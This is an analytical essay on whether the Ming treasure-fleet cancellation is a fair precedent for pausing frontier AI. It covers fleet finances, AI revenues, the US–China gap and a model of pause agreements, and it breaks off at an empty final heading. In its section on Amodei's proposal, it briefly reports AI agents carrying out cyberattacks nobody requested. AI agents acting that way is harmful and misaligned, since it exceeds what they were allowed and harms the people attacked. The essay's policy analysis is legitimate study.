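# How far the Ming treasure fleet analogy holds for restraining advanced AI

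## The voyages, their end, and two arguments drawn from them

The Ming treasure voyages were seven naval expeditions that the Chinese state sent into the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433. Their commander was Zheng He, a Muslim eunuch from Yunnan in south-western China. The Ming court permanently ended the voyages in the mid-1430s. Portuguese ships reached India at the end of the same century, and the British navy defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–42), about four hundred years after the last voyage.

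People who argue about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn two opposite lessons from the voyages and their end. Some see a precedent for restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or use a capability one has or could have. Others see a warning that a country that gives up a capability ends up weaker than those that pursue it. Both lessons depend on claims about what the fleets did and why they stopped.

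### The fleets and their purposes

The Yongle Emperor, who launched the voyages, took the throne from his nephew in a civil war and began ordering ships almost at once. He reigned until 1424. In *The Zheng He Voyages*, Geoff Wade (2004) puts the missions at between 50 and 250 ships each, with 27,000 to 30,000 people on the largest missions. Two centuries later, the Dutch East India Company sent about ten ships a year to Asia in its first two decades. Historians disagree about the size of the biggest ships, the "treasure ships". *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014) gives their length as over 400 feet, while lower reconstructions put the fleet's large ships nearer 166 feet.

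The ships left on the winter monsoon. On the first three voyages they called at Champa (in present-day Vietnam), Java, Sumatra and Ceylon and went as far as Calicut in south-west India. The fourth voyage continued to Hormuz on the Persian Gulf, and the last three reached Arabia and East Africa. The voyages involved little exploration. Bruce Elleman, in his *Editor's Preface* to the historian Lo Jung-pang's book on the early Ming navy, notes that the sea route was already years if not decades old when Zheng He sailed it.

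Yongle had usurped the throne and wanted recognition. The fleets carried gifts and imperial letters to foreign rulers and brought back tribute envoys and precious goods for the palace. Chinese officials today usually describe the voyages as friendly diplomacy. Wade argues instead that the fleets were military missions meant to secure submission, and he compares them with two land campaigns of the period, the conquest of the Tai states of Yunnan and the invasion of northern Vietnam in 1406. He calls the voyages "proto maritime colonialism", meaning control of ports and shipping lanes by force or the threat of it, without rule over territory.

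His best evidence is a series of incidents in the Ming court's own chronicles. In 1407 the fleet fought a Chinese "pirate" leader at Palembang on Sumatra and reported 5,000 dead. The court then recognised a superintendent there whom Zheng He had probably picked. The same year, after a clash on Java killed 170 of Zheng He's men, the emperor demanded 60,000 *liang* of gold (about 2.2 tonnes) and told the Javanese king to consider what had happened in Vietnam. In 1411 Zheng He returned to Nanjing with a captive Sri Lankan king whose royal city he had taken, and in 1415 he brought back the leader of one side in what was probably a civil war in northern Sumatra.

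Wade's estimates of troop numbers are less reliable than his accounts of incidents. He suggests that perhaps 26,000 of the 28,000 people on some missions were military men, but the crew list he cites counts soldiers, sailors and clerks together as 26,800 of 27,400 people. Elsewhere he says only that each mission carried more than 20,000 soldiers, which is also an inference.

Many Chinese historians reject the colonial label. Sun (2020), of Zhejiang University, describes a 2014 conference in Canada where scholars from mainland China argued that the fighting was consistent with peaceful coexistence and was not comparable to what Europeans did later. Sun finds the label bizarre at first but reports that it has support among Western scholars. The dispute is mostly about what to call the incidents and what the Ming intended. For a comparison with AI, the name matters less than the fact that the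 fleets could do serious harm abroad, and sometimes did, so ending the voyages had a benefit as well as a drawback.

### The sea ban and the end of the fleets

Popular accounts often merge two Ming policies. The *haijin*, or sea ban, prohibited private overseas trade and travel. The first Ming emperor introduced it in 1371, amid piracy and rebellion along the coast, more than thirty years before the first treasure fleet sailed. He made private foreign trade punishable by death and allowed only trade that accompanied official tribute missions. The treasure fleets belonged to the state, so the ban did not apply to them. It may even have helped them. Yiu Siu (2023) argues in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* that Yongle enforced the ban strictly in part because it protected the court's monopoly on overseas goods.

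The decision to end the fleets was separate, and it took about fifteen years to become final. In the spring of 1421, lightning set fire to three new halls in the palace at Beijing. Yongle thought the fire might be a warning from Heaven and invited criticism from his officials, who aimed much of it at the voyages. He suspended the voyages but also imprisoned leading critics. The sixth fleet still sailed later that year to take foreign envoys home. Early in 1424, Yongle sent Zheng He out again but died that summer. His son, the Hongxi Emperor, owed his throne to the civil officials and cancelled the voyages in his first decree.

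Hongxi died within a year. His successor, the Xuande Emperor, was closer in temperament to Yongle, and in 1430 he ordered a seventh voyage, which left in January 1431 and returned in 1433. Xuande died in 1435 and left the throne to an eight-year-old boy. The officials who governed in his name cancelled all further plans, abolished the post in charge of seagoing ships, and had ships broken up or converted.

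The Ming state restricted private sailors most when it was most active at sea itself, and it relaxed the sea ban after its own voyages ended. In 1431, with the last fleet under way, Xuande refused a request from Zhejiang province to let coastal people fish at sea. In 1437 the court granted the same request from another coastal region, and private traders used fishing as cover for voyages abroad. The court tightened the ban again from 1449, when pirates and rebels were overrunning parts of the coast, and it formally allowed private overseas trade only in 1567. Siu concludes that the end of the state voyages made room for private ones. Part of the evidence is a rise in recorded smuggling cases, which could also reflect better policing, but the dates of the court's decisions are independent of those records.

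### Why the court stopped

Cost is the usual explanation for the end of the voyages. Wade mentions their huge expense, and senior ministers had called them wasteful for years. But they were a small part of Yongle's spending. He was also building a new capital, reopening the Grand Canal, occupying Vietnam and fighting five campaigns against the Mongols, and his government printed money until prices ran out of control. Siu suggests that officials singled out the voyages because attacking the emperor's whole programme would have been dangerous, and that they most resented paying for fleets whose proceeds went to the palace.

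Another explanation is the threat on the northern frontier. Yongle had moved the capital close to the Mongol border, and in 1449 the Mongols captured the reigning emperor in battle. Lo Jung-pang, in his author's preface printed after Elleman's, treats that defeat as the moment when military resources shifted from sea to land. Elleman also raises the loss of Vietnam in 1427 and the collapse of the paper currency as possible factors. The frontier surely mattered, but officials had begun dismantling the fleet fourteen years before the defeat. The defeat therefore better explains why no later emperor managed to restart the voyages than why they stopped.

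The struggle between civil officials and palace eunuchs best fits the sequence of decisions. Eunuchs commanded the fleets and held the keys to the treasuries, and the officials had little say over either. The voyages halted when an emperor was under pressure, indebted to his officials or still a child, and they resumed when a strong emperor got his way. Xuande ordered the seventh voyage immediately after the death of Xia Yuanji, the minister who had run the empire's finances for three decades and opposed the fleets throughout. Cost alone does not easily explain that timing, since the voyages had not become any cheaper. Some historians object that Zheng He got on well with many high officials and that the worst hostility between the two groups came later. This objection is weaker against Siu's version, which concerns control of the budget and does not require personal enmity. Siu also grants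 that other causes contributed, including the decline of piracy after the 1420s.

On any of these accounts, the court stopped the voyages because of money, the frontier and a power struggle at home, not because it feared what the fleets might do.

### The precedent argument and the cautionary argument

Both arguments entered the AI debate in 2023. That March, Elon Musk and other technology figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The proposal concerned what people now call frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time and the work of building them.

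The precedent argument is a reply to those who expect that a long halt to AI would end in disaster, or that only a worldwide police state could enforce it. Its proponents point to technologies that societies have held back with ordinary laws and institutions, such as new nuclear power plants in the United States and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They include the treasure fleets in the list. Applied to the fleets, the argument has these steps:

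1. Ming China led the world in a powerful capability, and its government gave that capability up by a political decision.
2. The halt lasted, and it had effects well beyond China, including a delay to colonialism.
3. Halting progress in one field does not bring down the rest of society, which carries on much as before.
4. Frontier AI is open to similar treatment, because only a few companies can do the leading work and they need large amounts of computing hardware that governments can track.
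5. So governments could halt frontier AI for decades without catastrophe.

The first step is sound within limits, though two emperors reversed the decision before it held. The fleets are still an odd example to include in the list, and the argument's proponents admit this, saying they are unsure whether colonialism counts as a technology at all. The Ming gave up a state programme that used ships, which is quite different from banning research. The proponents also accept that the decision may have altered China's development for centuries. This is hard to reconcile with the third step, and the opposing argument starts from it.

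Human Progress, a website about long-run improvements in living standards, published the cautionary argument in 2023 as a case against the proposed pause. Its article covers a good deal of Ming policy, from dress codes to the civil service examinations, but the part that concerns the sea comes down to this:

1. China before the Ming led the world in technology and had its most advanced trading fleet.
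2. Ming rulers valued stability over progress and restricted seafaring, first through the *haijin* and most visibly by destroying Zheng He's fleet.
3. China stagnated, while Europeans developed the maritime and naval technology that China had suppressed.
4. Europeans used that technology to overtake China and later to humiliate it in the Opium Wars, so that Ming policy contributed significantly to the Great Divergence, the process by which western Europe became much richer and more powerful than China.
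5. A pause in AI would be a mistake of the same kind and could set the United States back by decades.

The second step conflates the two Ming policies. It could mean that China lost by ending a state fleet or that it lost by suppressing private trade, and these claims need different evidence. They also have different counterparts today. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a legal pause would resemble the *haijin*, or sea ban, more than the end of the treasure fleets. The pause discussed in 2023 was to last only six months, though, whereas the sea ban lasted, with varying strictness, for nearly two hundred years.

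The fourth step contains a general claim that does not depend on the Ming example. Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Groups can ignore a new technology for a while, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. If this is right, the fleets are one illustration among many, and a questionable one unless China had a competitor at sea.

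Few other uses of the Ming case from 2025 or 2026 have been found. One is *To Compute or to Calculate*, an essay posted in May 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with a large AI safety readership. The essay criticizes companies that stop their engineers from using the AI tools they prefer, which is a narrower restriction than a pause. It compares these companies to the Ming state cutting shipwrights and navigators off from their trade. It dates the sea ban to after Yongle's death, about fifty years too late.

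Proposals for restraint have also changed since 2023. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for an international deal in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". The slowdown is meant to spread the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The Ming court, by contrast, ended its voyages alone and sought no promises from anyone else.

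Whether a stop is wise, for a fleet or for frontier AI, depends on four quantities:

- Benefits forgone are whatever the capability would have gone on to yield. For the fleets this means goods, revenue and prestige; for AI, Human Progress names better medicine and the automation of dull work.
- Ground lost to rivals is the advantage that others gain in the meantime. It is likely to be largest when the leader has a peer rival, a competitor able to match it in the same capability soon after it stops.
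- The cost of restarting depends on reversibility, that is, how quickly and cheaply a country can restore the capability, both technically and politically. Where restarting is easy, stopping has option value: it keeps the choice open until more is known.
- Harm avoided is the damage the capability would have done, such as the deaths at Palembang. Here the two sides of the AI debate are furthest apart. Human Progress mentions data collection and short-term jolts to the labour market, while the plan that Axios described is meant to guard against losing control of AI altogether.

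## What the voyages earned, compared with AI

According to the precedent argument, the Ming government gave up something valuable when it ended the treasure fleets. If the fleets lost money, the court had an ordinary reason to stop them, and they are a poor guide to AI, which already brings a few companies tens of billions of dollars a year in sales. Historians disagree about whether the fleets lost money, and AI's finances are also less certain than its sales suggest.

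### The case that the fleets lost money

The voyages are commonly seen as a costly display with little return. This view rests largely on the tribute system, under which foreign rulers sent goods to the emperor and received gifts in exchange. Jerry Liu's *Does Culture Matter?* collects evidence that emperors intended the gifts to be worth more than the tribute. The first Ming emperor stated this as a principle in 1372. In 1403, when an official wanted to tax goods that envoys from western India were selling privately, Yongle refused, saying that the income would be trivial compared with the loss of dignity. By Liu's account, Yongle also returned the first 10,000 *liang* of the gold he had demanded from Java and cancelled the other 50,000.

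Sea trade also brought the treasury very little in later years. Around 1570–90, maritime tariffs yielded about 70,000 taels of silver a year (a tael, or *liang*, is about 37 grams), out of a total revenue near 30 million. But that was well over a century after the last voyage. The stories about gifts mostly concern what foreigners brought to China. Zheng He's fleets also acquired goods abroad, so the court's generosity doesn't settle whether the voyages lost money.

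Estimates of the cost are rough. Liu, following a calculation by Su Ming-Yang, starts from shipyard records, in which labour for a mid-sized warship cost about 75 taels. He scales this up by capacity to get 375 taels of labour for a treasure ship. If materials cost as much as labour, a fleet of 100 treasure ships and 200 warships would cost about 100,000 taels. Liu triples this to allow for the expedition itself and reaches a maximum of 300,000 taels a year, or 1 to 1.2 percent of the government's revenue.

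Most of those steps are assumptions, and the tripling looks too small. It leaves about 200,000 taels a year for everything except the ships. With roughly 27,000 people aboard, that is around seven taels each for food, pay, gifts and trade goods. But even at three times the estimate, the cost would have been below 4 percent of revenue.

The best-known complaint about the cost came from Liu Daxia, a defence official, in 1473, when the emperor was considering a new expedition. Liu Daxia said the earlier voyages had cost hundreds of thousands in money and grain and caused more than ten thousand casualties, and he asked what good the treasures had done the state. Jerry Liu treats this as rough support for the 300,000-tael estimate, but it is weak support because Liu Daxia was arguing against a new voyage forty years after the last one, and the text that records his speech dates from 1574.

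### Who paid and who collected

Siu thinks the voyages brought in more than they cost, but that the officials who ended them still had good reason to hate them, because of how the Ming court handled its money.

Tax income from across the empire went into central storehouses that the palace and the government shared. Officials kept the accounts and eunuchs held the keys. This worked well enough under the first emperor, because he and his officials both wanted to spend little. Yongle, who had much larger plans, put senior eunuchs in charge of the storehouses and gave the fleet commanders special edicts that let them withdraw money and goods directly. A travel account by Zheng He's secretary preserves three of these edicts. Officials could not stop the withdrawals, which counted as normal expenditure.

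The ships' cargo went into stores that the eunuchs controlled. The first Ming emperor had used executions to enforce the convention that foreign relations belonged to the emperor alone. The emperor was therefore entitled to whatever his missions brought back, and officials could touch the goods only with his permission. Yet the officials had to pay for the voyages and Yongle's other projects, so they took money from disaster relief, roads and irrigation, and imposed extra levies. They lost money on the voyages even if the court as a whole made some. They also feared the precedent, since an emperor who could spend on ships without them could do the same for anything else.

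The court's profit is hard to estimate. Siu puts the gross profit on reselling pepper in China at 700 to 1,900 percent or more, based on Siu's own research, which was then unpublished. Gross profit excludes the cost of ships, crews and soldiers, so a voyage could earn a huge margin on pepper and still lose money. The quantities seem to have been large. In 1436 officials ordered a eunuch commander in Nanjing, in the child emperor's name, to hand over three million catties (roughly 1,800 tonnes) of pepper and sappanwood, a dyewood. This also suggests that the palace had trouble selling everything it imported, in which case the best margins probably did not apply to the whole cargo.

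Siu's account of who controlled the money is better supported than the claim that the voyages made a profit. As soon as the officials took charge in 1435, they audited every eunuch office in the palace, and they soon took over the storehouses. In 1436 they gave the emperor a fixed income of his own, 15 percent of the empire's tax grain, converted into silver. Six years later the court founded a separate national treasury under the Ministry of Revenue. Officials who only thought the ships too expensive would not have needed to do all this.

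### Private trade after the fleets

Besides the fishing permit of 1437 and the rise in smuggling cases, Siu has other evidence that private merchants took up much of the trade the state had left. Most of the smuggling cases Siu found in the court's records up to 1529 involved local officials or military officers, so the people responsible for enforcing the sea ban often had a stake in breaking it. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian after 1452 and in Zhejiang after 1472. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean who survived a shipwreck on the Chinese coast in 1488, described merchants who constantly travelled abroad and openly sold foreign goods.

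Jerry Liu, by contrast, finds very few recorded cases of smuggling between 1380 and 1450, or even 1500, and infers that the trade stayed small and dangerous. But court records are a poor measure of a trade that local officials had joined. Ch'oe Pu's diary avoids that problem, though it describes the 1480s and can't show what happened in the 1440s. Private trade was clearly substantial by the time he saw it, but how quickly it grew after the last fleet is less certain.

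China as a whole gave up less overseas trade than its government did, because private merchants recovered some of what the court abandoned, mostly illegally. An effective halt to frontier AI would also bind private companies, so no one in the country could take over the business.

### What AI earns and what it costs

Sales of frontier AI are large and growing fast. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly twelve times as much as a year earlier. Most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of data its models process (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026).

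Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to the cost of renting extra computing capacity at short notice. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) that the third-quarter net loss, which includes items outside day-to-day operations, was $23.3 billion.

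Many of the figures in circulation are run rates, which extend a recent period's revenue to a full year and so include money that a company has not yet earned. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, while its actual third-quarter sales, multiplied by four, come to $68 billion. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August, which they say is about as fast as, or faster than, any company of that size has ever grown.

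The companies are planning their spending on the assumption that growth like this will continue. By November, Anthropic had made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, which is more than $100 billion a year and exceeds its current run-rate revenue. Anthropic can pay those bills only if its sales keep growing or investors keep providing money. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion.

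The palace may have profited from the fleets, and the leading AI developers have yet to show that their sales can cover their costs for long. It is therefore doubtful both that the voyages paid badly and that AI pays well. The clearer difference is who gets the money. An AI company decides whether to build its next model and collects the revenue from it, while its investors accept losses now for a share of later profits. The Ming officials paid for the fleets but had no claim on the proceeds.

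### Overspending as a cause of decline

The size of these commitments has prompted a historical warning that runs against the cautionary argument. In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the United States and China as "AI empires". They argue that empires seldom fall to a rival and more often exhaust themselves holding on to what they have.

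Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt give the example of HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain launched in 1906 that was so advanced it made the rest of Britain's own fleet obsolete. Britain lost the lead it had built up over a century, and Germany could compete almost from a level start. In the arms race that followed, Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as its government was taking on the cost of old-age pensions. They conclude that the contest between Washington and Beijing may be decided by who can afford the AI race rather than by who first builds a machine with general human abilities.

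They add that a great power can usually manage only two of three things: a technological lead, worldwide strategic commitments and generous welfare. American interest payments, at about $881 billion in 2024, had overtaken defence spending, according to a Chinese edition of the essay on the news site Huxiu (2026). Andrew Watt, responding on Substack, objects that debt in a country's own currency is a problem for policymakers to manage, not a crushing burden. His objection weakens the comparison with Britain after 1945, when it sold imperial assets to pay its war debts. It applies less to private AI companies, which cannot issue dollars to pay their suppliers.

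Yongle's reign fits the warning fairly well. Siu reports that many scholars think the economy was close to collapse by its end. But if the fleets took only a few percent of revenue, stopping them could not have helped the budget much. AI may be different, because spending on it is so large that it could become the main strain by itself.

### Whether anyone resisted a temptation

Giving up something valuable counts as restraint in a strong sense only if the people deciding would have gained by continuing. The research group AI Impacts uses a similar test. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects "resisted technological temptations", cases in which people had an incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harms that would not soon fall on themselves, such as risks to distant people. The group has investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials.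 The precedent argument also cites the last two. The collection does not include the treasure fleets.

On Siu's account they would fail the test. The officials who ended the voyages had little to gain from them and were worried about the harm the voyages were already doing to their own budgets. The emperor had an incentive to continue, but in 1435 he was a child and others decided for him. Yongle came a little closer to passing when he suspended the voyages in 1421, since he gave up something he wanted. But he did it because he feared that Heaven was displeased with him, and he ordered another voyage within three years.

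Jerry Liu's explanation would bring the case nearer to passing. Liu argues that the court could easily have afforded the fleets and that officials opposed them because Confucian ideas of good government condemned extravagance and overworking the people. Among 899 official letters to Ming emperors in three collections, nearly 30 percent were about virtuous rule. If that concern was sincere, officials were partly acting for the sake of others. But sixteenth-century editors chose those letters, presumably favoring moral advice, and Ming officials used this language about almost everything. Officials also sacrificed nothing by using it here, because virtue and self-interest both gave them reason to oppose the fleets. And their concern was for people in China, not for the people the fleets had attacked abroad.

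Research on technologies that countries dropped without waiting for others suggests that this was easier when the payoff was distant and uncertain, when there was nothing profitable to sell along the way, or when a single institution controlled the whole effort.

| Condition | Treasure fleets | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain payoff | In part: the palace received valuable goods, but officials saw no return | In part: sales are large, but lasting profits depend on further growth |
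| No profitable uses along the way | Doubtful: each voyage could bring back goods to resell | No: companies sell today's models while they build the next |
| A single owner | Yes: the court owned the ships and commanded the crews | No: rival companies in at least two countries develop it |

Ownership probably mattered most. One court owned everything, so whoever controlled it could end the voyages by decree, and no shareholder or customer could object. No one has that kind of control over AI.

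The fleets can still serve as a precedent for a narrower claim, that a government can end a capability that may be profitable overall if the people who set policy bear its costs while someone else keeps the proceeds. Something similar could happen with AI if governments came to see themselves as paying for the damage while a few companies kept the income. But the fleets are no precedent for a voluntary halt by AI developers, which would require people to fear a capability's effects on others enough to give it up while it was making them rich.

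## Rivals and the ease of starting again

When the Ming court gave up its fleets, no other state could take its place at sea, and for some time afterwards the court could have sent out another fleet. The leading developers of frontier AI, by contrast, have close competitors. A pause would preserve some of what a developer needs to start again but put the rest at risk.

### No rival at sea

In 1433 no other state could have put 27,000 people to sea in a single fleet. Portugal was still working its way down the Atlantic coast of Africa, and its sailors first passed Cape Bojador, in what is now Western Sahara, in 1434. Vasco da Gama set out for India in 1497 with four ships and fewer than 200 men. Jorge Álvares, the first Portuguese captain known to have reached China by sea, landed near Guangzhou in 1513, eighty years after Zheng He's last fleet came home.

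The Mongols were the enemies who could threaten the dynasty, and ocean-going ships were no use against them. In the short run, the court lost almost no ground to rivals by stopping the voyages, and it had decades to change its mind. But nobody in Beijing in 1435 could have named the country that would later send warships, so having no visible rival protected the dynasty less than it seemed to.

The geographer Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), emphasizes China's political unity. Diamond argues that court factions fought elsewhere too, but one government ruled the whole Chinese coast, so one faction's victory stopped all the fleets at once. The decision then became irreversible, because no shipyards remained to build ships that could have shown it was a mistake. In divided Europe, several rulers and nobles turned Columbus down before the Spanish monarchs paid for his ships.

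The main objection to Diamond's argument is that private merchants kept sailing abroad in defiance of the sea ban, so shipyards and skills survived outside the state. His argument holds for the treasure fleets, which had a single owner, but not for Chinese seafaring in general.

With several competing developers, AI today looks more like Diamond's Europe: a researcher whose employer decides to stop can join another one.

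### A gap of months

Estimates of the American lead over China mostly run from a few months to about a year. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the lag was several months or more, and that a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese developers back. The latest figure is a forecast from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

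Chinese state media describe a much closer contest. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. That figure is hard to compare with the others, because gaining a few points on a test can take a month or a year.

All of these numbers describe a race in which both sides are running. As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, what matters for a pause is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese capability is homegrown, and some comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If much of it comes from the United States, a slowdown there would slow China too.

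### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's reply

In September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on making models safe could greatly reduce the danger.

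His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. None of these steps would halt the training of new models.

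In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, he expected such measures to widen America's lead significantly over three to five years. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down the calls for a slowdown.

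Amodei's two requests are in tension. Holding China back would give American companies room to slow down, but it would also give Beijing reason to see the slowdown as a way to keep China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he quotes Amodei's follow-up essay, which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland replies that making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate a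 joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

### A worked example: one country pauses, then both do

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for how long a leader can halt before a follower catches up. In its model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it picks up from the leader. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. If *G* is the gap when the leader halts, *a* the follower's own monthly progress and *δ* the share that diffusion closes each month, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

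Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and call that gap 100 points. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month. At first, the follower gains 16.7 points a month in total, so 100 points equals six months of progress at that rate. If the leader then halts, the follower is still about 31 points behind after six months, because it gains less from diffusion as the gap shrinks. It catches up after 12 months, twice the length of the original lead.

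Next, suppose both countries pause at the start, and each worries that the other will secretly resume. The gap stays at 100 points, but both keep adding chips. In Gan's fuller model, computing power doubles every six months, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it goes.

An agreement has to make cheating unattractive. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the two end up racing. With these payoffs, a country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being discovered in time reaches about 32 percent. As the time available to respond shrinks, inspectors have to discover cheating faster to maintain that chance, which costs more. The table gives the inspection effort needed, measured as the average number of discoveries a month if a country is cheating. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056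 discoveries a month.

| Months into the joint pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Inspection effort needed | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement remains workable until month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. A follower with the leader's computing power but still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement to work at the original inspection cost.

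These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the payoffs without evidence about what governments want. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the same example, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts. The general mechanism is more dependable than the numbers, but it relies on computing power continuing to grow, so a deal that also limited new chips would slow the process.

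Gan's results also bear on the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. A leader that slows down without halting keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Keeping that minimum pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power in Gan's example. But going that slowly while the follower races cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 80 to 72 percent. A somewhat faster steady pace, with a quarter of the leader's computing power devoted to safety research, lowers it to 41 percent. Halting for a year while safety research continues lowers it to 29 percent if the leader halts alone, and only slightly further, to 27 percent, if both countries halt. But the leader would be overtaken if it halted alone for longer than a year, whereas a joint pause can continue. This supports Lifland's view that a long delay needs an international agreement. A two-year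 joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent if the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its development. The figure is 79 percent if the follower's programme stays dangerous until it too is complete.

### Rebuilding the treasure fleet

The Ming state could build ships quickly. Yongle took the throne in 1402, ordered ocean-going ships in 1403 and sent out the first fleet in 1405. Orders in the court's chronicles add up to roughly 2,000 ships built or refitted by 1419, although many were ordinary transports. When Xuande revived the voyages in 1430, the fleet left about seven months after his order, helped by the ships and experienced crews that were still available.

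A better test of recovery came a century later, after long neglect. When the official Zhu Wan took charge of coastal defence in Zhejiang and Fujian in 1547, only one or two in ten of the warships and patrol boats remained, according to the dynasty's official history. Pirate raids peaked in the following decade. Commanders such as Qi Jiguang and Yu Dayou assembled new fleets, and by the late 1560s they had broken the largest pirate bands. In 1598 a Ming fleet fought beside the Korean navy against the Japanese at Noryang, off Korea's southern coast.

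So a neglected navy could recover within about twenty years, once the government had an urgent reason to pay for it. But the revived navy consisted of smaller warships for use near home. No Ming government tried to send another great fleet to the Indian Ocean, so we can't tell from the revival whether one could have.

Some knowledge did disappear. In 1553 Li Zhaoxiang, an official at the Longjiang shipyard in Nanjing, wrote a detailed treatise on the yard with drawings and measurements of many kinds of vessel, but none of the treasure ships. By then nobody alive had worked on one, so builders would have had to design the largest ships from scratch. But a long-distance fleet did not need ships of that size, and private builders were still making seagoing vessels.

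The well-known story that the loss was due to sabotage is doubtful. Liu Daxia, the defence official who spoke against a new expedition in 1473, supposedly hid or burned Zheng He's records so that no one could repeat the voyages. In the version from 1574, he hides the papers and says they ought to be destroyed, and only in later versions does he burn them. The official history contains a very similar story about him, but there the papers concern the invasion of Vietnam, so later writers may have confused the two. Useful records survived in any case, including travel accounts by members of the expeditions and a chart of the route that appeared in a military handbook in the 1620s.

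The technical obstacles to resuming the voyages were probably modest for the first few decades and grew as shipwrights died and yards decayed. The political obstacles appeared much sooner. A new emperor could reverse the suspensions of the 1420s because the ships, the crews and the palace's access to money remained. After 1435 the civil officials had removed both the ships and the palace's access to money. By 1473 an emperor interested in another voyage faced officials with the motive and the means to block it.

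Some modern moratoriums also end quickly while others harden into lasting bans, as Matthew Barnett observes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, but a 1958 pause in nuclear testing led to the 1963 treaty that still forbids tests above ground. Barnett worries that a pause in AI could also become lasting, even if its supporters meant it to be short. The history of the treasure fleets partly supports that worry, since two temporary stops preceded the permanent one. But the last stop became permanent because its opponents lost control of the money and the ships, whereas a pause in AI would leave wealthy companies with strong reasons to lobby for its end.

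### Restarting AI

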